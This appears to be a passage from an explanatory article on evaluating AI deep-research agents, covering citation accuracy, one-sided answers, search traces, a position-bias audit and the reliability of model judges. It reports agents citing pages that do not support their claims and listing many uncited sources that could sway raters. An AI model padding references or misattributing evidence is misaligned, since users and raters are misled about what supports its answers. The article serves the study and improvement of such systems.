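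Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.116, and FutureSearch's system, which combines several agents' forecasts, scored 0.112. The score reflects forecasting skill and what each model learned in training, as well as research. Opus 5 had the latest training cutoff of the models tested, which may have helped it search for the right things.

### Support for each claim

To check citations, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, split each answer into statements and compare every statement with every source the answer lists. They record which sources each statement cites and which ones actually support it, then calculate

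Citation accuracy = accurate citations / all citations

Citation thoroughness = accurate citations / all possible accurate citations

In one example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its citation accuracy is 57%. The listed sources could have supported statements in ten places, but the answer cites them accurately in only four, so its thoroughness is 40%.

Comparing the sources an answer lists with those it cites exposes padding. In August 2025, YouChat's deep research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer but left 66% of them uncited. A rater who likes long reference lists might reward such an answer.

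An answer can score perfectly on both measures and still leave out the evidence against it. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues therefore also checked whether each answer to 168 debate questions included points on both sides. Of the deep research systems they tested, GPT-5's did best, but 55% of its answers were one-sided, compared with 95% of Copilot's. This measure is crude, since a single sentence on the other side is enough to pass. Some questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", also invited a one-sided answer.

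A page can support a claim and still be wrong. Ratings of source quality address this problem, but they usually cover whole sites, and a good site can publish a bad page. Bosse and colleagues used a narrower test for tasks that involved finding a number, requiring the agent's source to be at least as reliable as the one a human researcher had chosen. In one run, OpenAI's o3 accepted a poor-quality figure even though the task asked for the best one available and a much better source was the second search result. Checking only whether the cited page contained the number would have missed this.

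### Records of the search

A trace is a log of an agent's queries, the results it received and the pages it opened. A developer can use a trace to check, as Xiao and Yu did, whether counter-evidence appeared in the results, whether the agent opened it and whether it affected the answer.

Zhan and colleagues reconstructed traces from what commercial research products show their users. They checked each claim in the agents' notes and final reports against the pages retrieved. Depending on the agent, 10 to 15% of claims had no support in those pages, and another 7 to 21% cited the wrong page.

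The agents also made less use of what they found later in a search, even when it was more relevant, and they favored information that many passages repeated. Among the most relevant groups of passages, the agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. This resembles people's readiness to believe a repeated claim, but the researchers didn't vary the repetition experimentally. They also counted a group as ignored if it supported none of the agent's claims, which doesn't distinguish an agent that rightly rejected a passage from one that never noticed it.

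Traces can also be incomplete. Grok's website doesn't show how the agent plans its searches, and Gemini's research agent shows only the URLs it visited and summaries of what it found.

Obvious faults in a trace may also explain little about the result, because an agent can avoid them and still choose the wrong number. Bosse and colleagues counted how often agents invented details, repeated an action or forgot something they had already found. Together, these counts explained only about 13% of the variation in scores when used to predict the results of new runs.

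### An audit with five results

A developer can adapt the earlier tests of result order and source names into a small audit. Suppose the developer saves five search results, A to E, in the order the search engine returned them, and the agent opens A first in 14 of 20 runs. The agent might choose A because it is at the top or because it looks like the best page.

To find out, the developer shows the agent the same results in five orders (ABCDE, EABCD, DEABC, CDEAB and BCDEA) and runs each order 20 times. The table shows how often the agent opened each page first, by the page's position in the results.

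| Page | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| D | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| E | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| Total | 42 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 100 |

If neither the page nor its position mattered, every row and column would total about 20 first openings. Page A totals 42 even though it appeared equally often in every position, so the agent prefers something about the page. The first position also totals 42, and every page appeared there equally often, so the agent favors that position too. When A moves down from the top, its share of first openings falls from 70% to 35%.

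The agent could prefer A because of its content or its web address. The developer could find out which by swapping A's and B's addresses and running the audit again. If the agent now prefers B, it was responding to the address.

B comes directly after A in four of the five rotations, so the agent might pass over B because it follows a stronger result. Running each order in reverse as well would put B directly before A just as often. The developer also needs many questions, because 100 runs of one question show only how the agent handles that question. With 200 questions and one run per order, the audit would take 1,000 runs, or 2,000 with the reversed orders.

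A position effect on which pages the agent opens does no harm if all five pages give the same correct answer. The developer should therefore include questions for which one page gives a wrong answer, and compare how often the agent gives that answer when the page is first and when it is lower down.

To test how an agent responds to counter-evidence, the developer could add a page with strong evidence against its answer in some runs and a page with a weak objection in others. A sound agent would reconsider mainly after the strong evidence. An agent that changed its answer equally often in both cases would be suggestible.

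### People and agents with the same search tool

An agent's score is more informative when people have tried the same task with the same tools. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested people and agents on 500 questions, giving both a keyword search engine for 800 PDF documents, such as financial reports and government records. The best agent, which used Gemini 3 Pro, was exactly as accurate as the people.

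| | People | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Correct after one query | about 50% | about 12% |
| Mistakes due to misunderstanding the right page | 64% | 43% |
| Effort statistic (lower is better) | 14.6 | 25.8 |

The effort statistic measures how strongly accuracy depends on the number of steps taken. The researchers sort the questions from fewest steps to most, then go through them in order, adding 1 − average accuracy for each right answer and subtracting average accuracy for each wrong one. The statistic is the gap between the highest and lowest running totals.

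For example, an agent that gets five quick questions right and five slow ones wrong has an average accuracy of 0.5. Its running total rises to 2.5 and falls back to 0, so its statistic is 2.5. If right and wrong answers alternated, the statistic would be 0.5. Hard questions take longer, so the statistic is most useful for comparing searchers on the same questions. Every agent scored worse than the people, often because it kept making small changes to a query that wasn't working.

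People and Gemini 3 Pro also succeeded on different questions. People alone answered 54 questions correctly, and Gemini alone answered another 53. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, people and Gemini scored 0.24, while pairs of similarly accurate models scored about 0.43. The models' weaknesses were therefore more like each other's than like people's. This is modest evidence that these agents didn't simply copy how people search.

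The researchers chose the test questions partly by how models had performed and reserved a fifth of the test for questions that models had failed, which may have put the agents at a disadvantage. The test also leaves out much of web research, because its documents weren't written to compete for attention or mislead readers, and nobody had to decide which publisher to trust.

### Reports or research

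Most evaluations of research agents score only the finished answer or report. Zhan and colleagues compared 11 earlier benchmarks and found that only two examined the research process.

Some recent evaluations still focus on the report. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, use Wikipedia to map what a report on each of 144 questions should cover. They measure how many major topics the report includes and how deeply it follows them, and combine the two as

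Coverage = √(breadth × depth)

A report with 80% breadth and 40% depth would score 57%, about the same as the best of the 16 agents tested. The score doesn't show how the agent chose its sources or whether it checked them.

Other evaluations look at more of the research process. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) uses a fixed collection of documents, so researchers can change the search engine and the agent separately. A better search engine made agents more accurate with fewer searches, so an agent's score on the live web can partly reflect the quality of its search engine. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) describes a method for identifying gaps in how an agent researched a question and prompting it to try again.

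| Evaluation | Material | What it scores | Process scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | 89 tasks in 2025, 169 by June 2026 | Answers, and source reliability on some tasks | Separately, for some agents |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 303 questions | Balance, confidence, sources and citations | No |
| *BrowseComp-Plus* | Questions on a fixed collection | Answers, retrieval and citations | Partly |
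| Zhan and colleagues | 100 difficult questions | Claims, plans and use of evidence | Yes |
| *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* | Research reports over several rounds | Reports, search volume and source coverage | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | 144 questions | Coverage of the subject | No |

The top score on *Deep Research Bench* was 0.51 in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.553 in June 2026. The two figures are hard to compare because the set of tasks had grown. The newer Opus 4.8 scored 0.502, so newer models don't always do better on this test. The June leaderboard predates the strongest models now available. Bosse and colleagues estimated that even a perfect agent would score only about 0.8, because some answers are subjective and the grading is imperfect.

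### How far to trust a model judge

Nearly all these evaluations use language models as judges, because people couldn't check so many claims. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000 judgments of whether a source supported a statement. In a sample of 100, their judge's decisions correlated at 0.62 with people's.

Some of their results are also hard to reconcile. Perplexity's deep research answers contained about six citations on average, 58% of them accurate, yet the listed sources supposedly supported only 2.5% of the relevant statements. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a different test from *Deep Research Bench* despite the similar name, put Perplexity's citation accuracy at 90%. The two tests used different questions and judges, and the product may have changed between them, so neither test's figures should be treated as a fixed property of the product.

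*DeepResearch Bench* also has a possible conflict of interest. A model judge scores each report against a reference report, according to *ScaffoldAgent* (2026), which uses the same test. In the original version, the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's research agent, built on the same model, wrote the reference reports. That agent came first among the four main research agents tested. It may have been the best, but the judge could also have given higher scores to reports that resembled its own model's work.

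Human judges are not a perfect standard either. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) found that people and GPT-4o gave the same label for citation support 56% of the time when they worked separately. Agreement rose to 72% when people edited GPT-4o's labels, perhaps because people tend to accept a label they have already seen. Most of the disagreements were about partial support. A second person who reviewed the disagreements sided with GPT-4o more often than with the first human judge.

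Narrow questions help when using a model to check a research trace. Bosse and colleagues found that a model asked to list any problems in a trace missed most of them and raised many false alarms. Asking about one type of fault in one step at a time worked much better but cost more.

Developers can also correct for a judge's known error rates. Suppose careful human checks show that a model judge accepts 90% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones. If it accepts 76% of an agent's claims, the true share of supported claims is

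(0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 80%

The PDF test included a correction of this kind. For web research, a developer should measure the judge's error rates separately for well-known and obscure sites. If the judge is more lenient toward well-known sites, a single correction for all sites would make an agent that favors them look better than it is.

### Remedies in training data and rewards

Wineburg and McGrew recorded fact-checkers leaving a site to investigate who runs it, but didn't train a model on the recordings. Training on such recordings would give a model examples of this habit. Developers would also need to include ordinary questions on which the top result is fine, or the model might learn to investigate everything.

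Raters could open the sources before choosing between answers. The closest evidence comes from Chandna and colleagues, who found that training improved accuracy when the model and its reward model could both read the full source. But they used stories instead of web pages, and a reward model instead of human raters.

Raters could check a few sources at random, since opening every one would be slow. If a quarter of an answer's citations are unsupported, checking two at random from a long list would catch at least one bad citation about 44% of the time, and checking five would do so about 76% of the time. Random checks would reward accuracy in every citation because the model couldn't predict which ones a rater would open.

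There is more direct evidence for rewarding citation support, which made a search agent more accurate in *Chaining the Evidence*. *Dr.Credit* (2026) goes further and rewards individual searches and page visits. Its comparison model has the same starting point, data and training budget but lacks these rewards, so the comparison isolates their effect. However, a single model judges the page visits, search results and final report, so any bias it has could affect every part of the reward.

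*ARBOR* (2026) derives its process rewards from the differences between successful and failed searches. This could reward a habit that merely accompanies success. For example, if the top result is usually right in training, opening it first will look like good technique. Including some searches with a misleading top result would make this error less likely.

Rewards for corroboration should count independent sources rather than pages. Suppose two sites are each right 70% of the time about yes-or-no claims. If they reach the same answer independently, the chance that it is right rises to

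0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84%

If one site copied the other, the chance stays at 70%. Rewarding an agent for each page that agrees would teach it to collect copies, like the reworded ones that misled Search-R1. Developers could teach an agent to recognize when two pages share a source by using tasks like Bosse and colleagues', in which the agent searches for a claim's original source.

Nakano and colleagues proposed debate but didn't try it. Models would present the evidence on both sides to a judge, including what a single answer might leave out. Xiao and Yu's simpler instruction to look for opposing evidence helped most of the models they tested but not MiniMax, so a debate would also depend on how well the judge weighs what the debaters find. A test of debate should include questions on which nearly all the evidence supports one side, because giving both sides equal space could make a settled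 question look open.
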